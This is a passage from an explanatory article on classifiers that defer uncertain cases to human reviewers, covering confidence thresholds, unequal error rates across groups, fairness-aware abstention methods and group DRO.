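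Final error matters most when reviews are quick and harmless, because it is what people experience. To minimise it in each group, the system should answer whenever its chance of error is below the reviewers' 10%. This requires a margin threshold of 0.55 in the stronger group and 1.10 in the weaker one, but both correspond to a 90% chance of being correct. One shared confidence threshold is therefore enough if the scores are calibrated within each group and reviewers are equally accurate for both.

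The two groups' final error rates will usually remain unequal, as they do here at 1.2% and 7.0%. An operator could equalise them by deferring every case, but that would raise both to 10%. Improving the reviews would help more. If the system answered every case in the stronger group, that group's error rate would be 2.3%, and the weaker group could match it only if reviewers erred on about 2.6% of the weaker group's deferred cases. Schreuder and Chzhen warn that their method assumes people handle deferred cases accurately and fairly, and *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) calls deferral "far from a neutral fix" for cases of high uncertainty.

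Some methods aim for fairness among the answered cases. Yin, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm*, choose which cases to defer to meet a fairness target while keeping every group's accuracy at least roughly at its original level. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, defer predictions that look unfair as well as uncertain ones. Ordinary deferral does not by itself make the answers fair. In the benchmark *FairlyUncertain* (2024), methods that could defer had the lowest error rates, but methods that answered everything did best on five of six fairness measures.

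### When the system needs to know the group

Separate thresholds require the system to know each person's group when it makes a decision, while group DRO and the sufficiency method need group labels only during training. Sagawa and colleagues also report that group DRO can keep the worst group's accuracy high even when the training groups are imperfectly specified.

Group DRO can also protect groups defined partly by the correct answer, such as blond men in CelebA or patients with fluid but no device, because developers know that answer during training. Separate thresholds cannot protect these groups, because choosing the threshold for a new case would require already knowing the answer.
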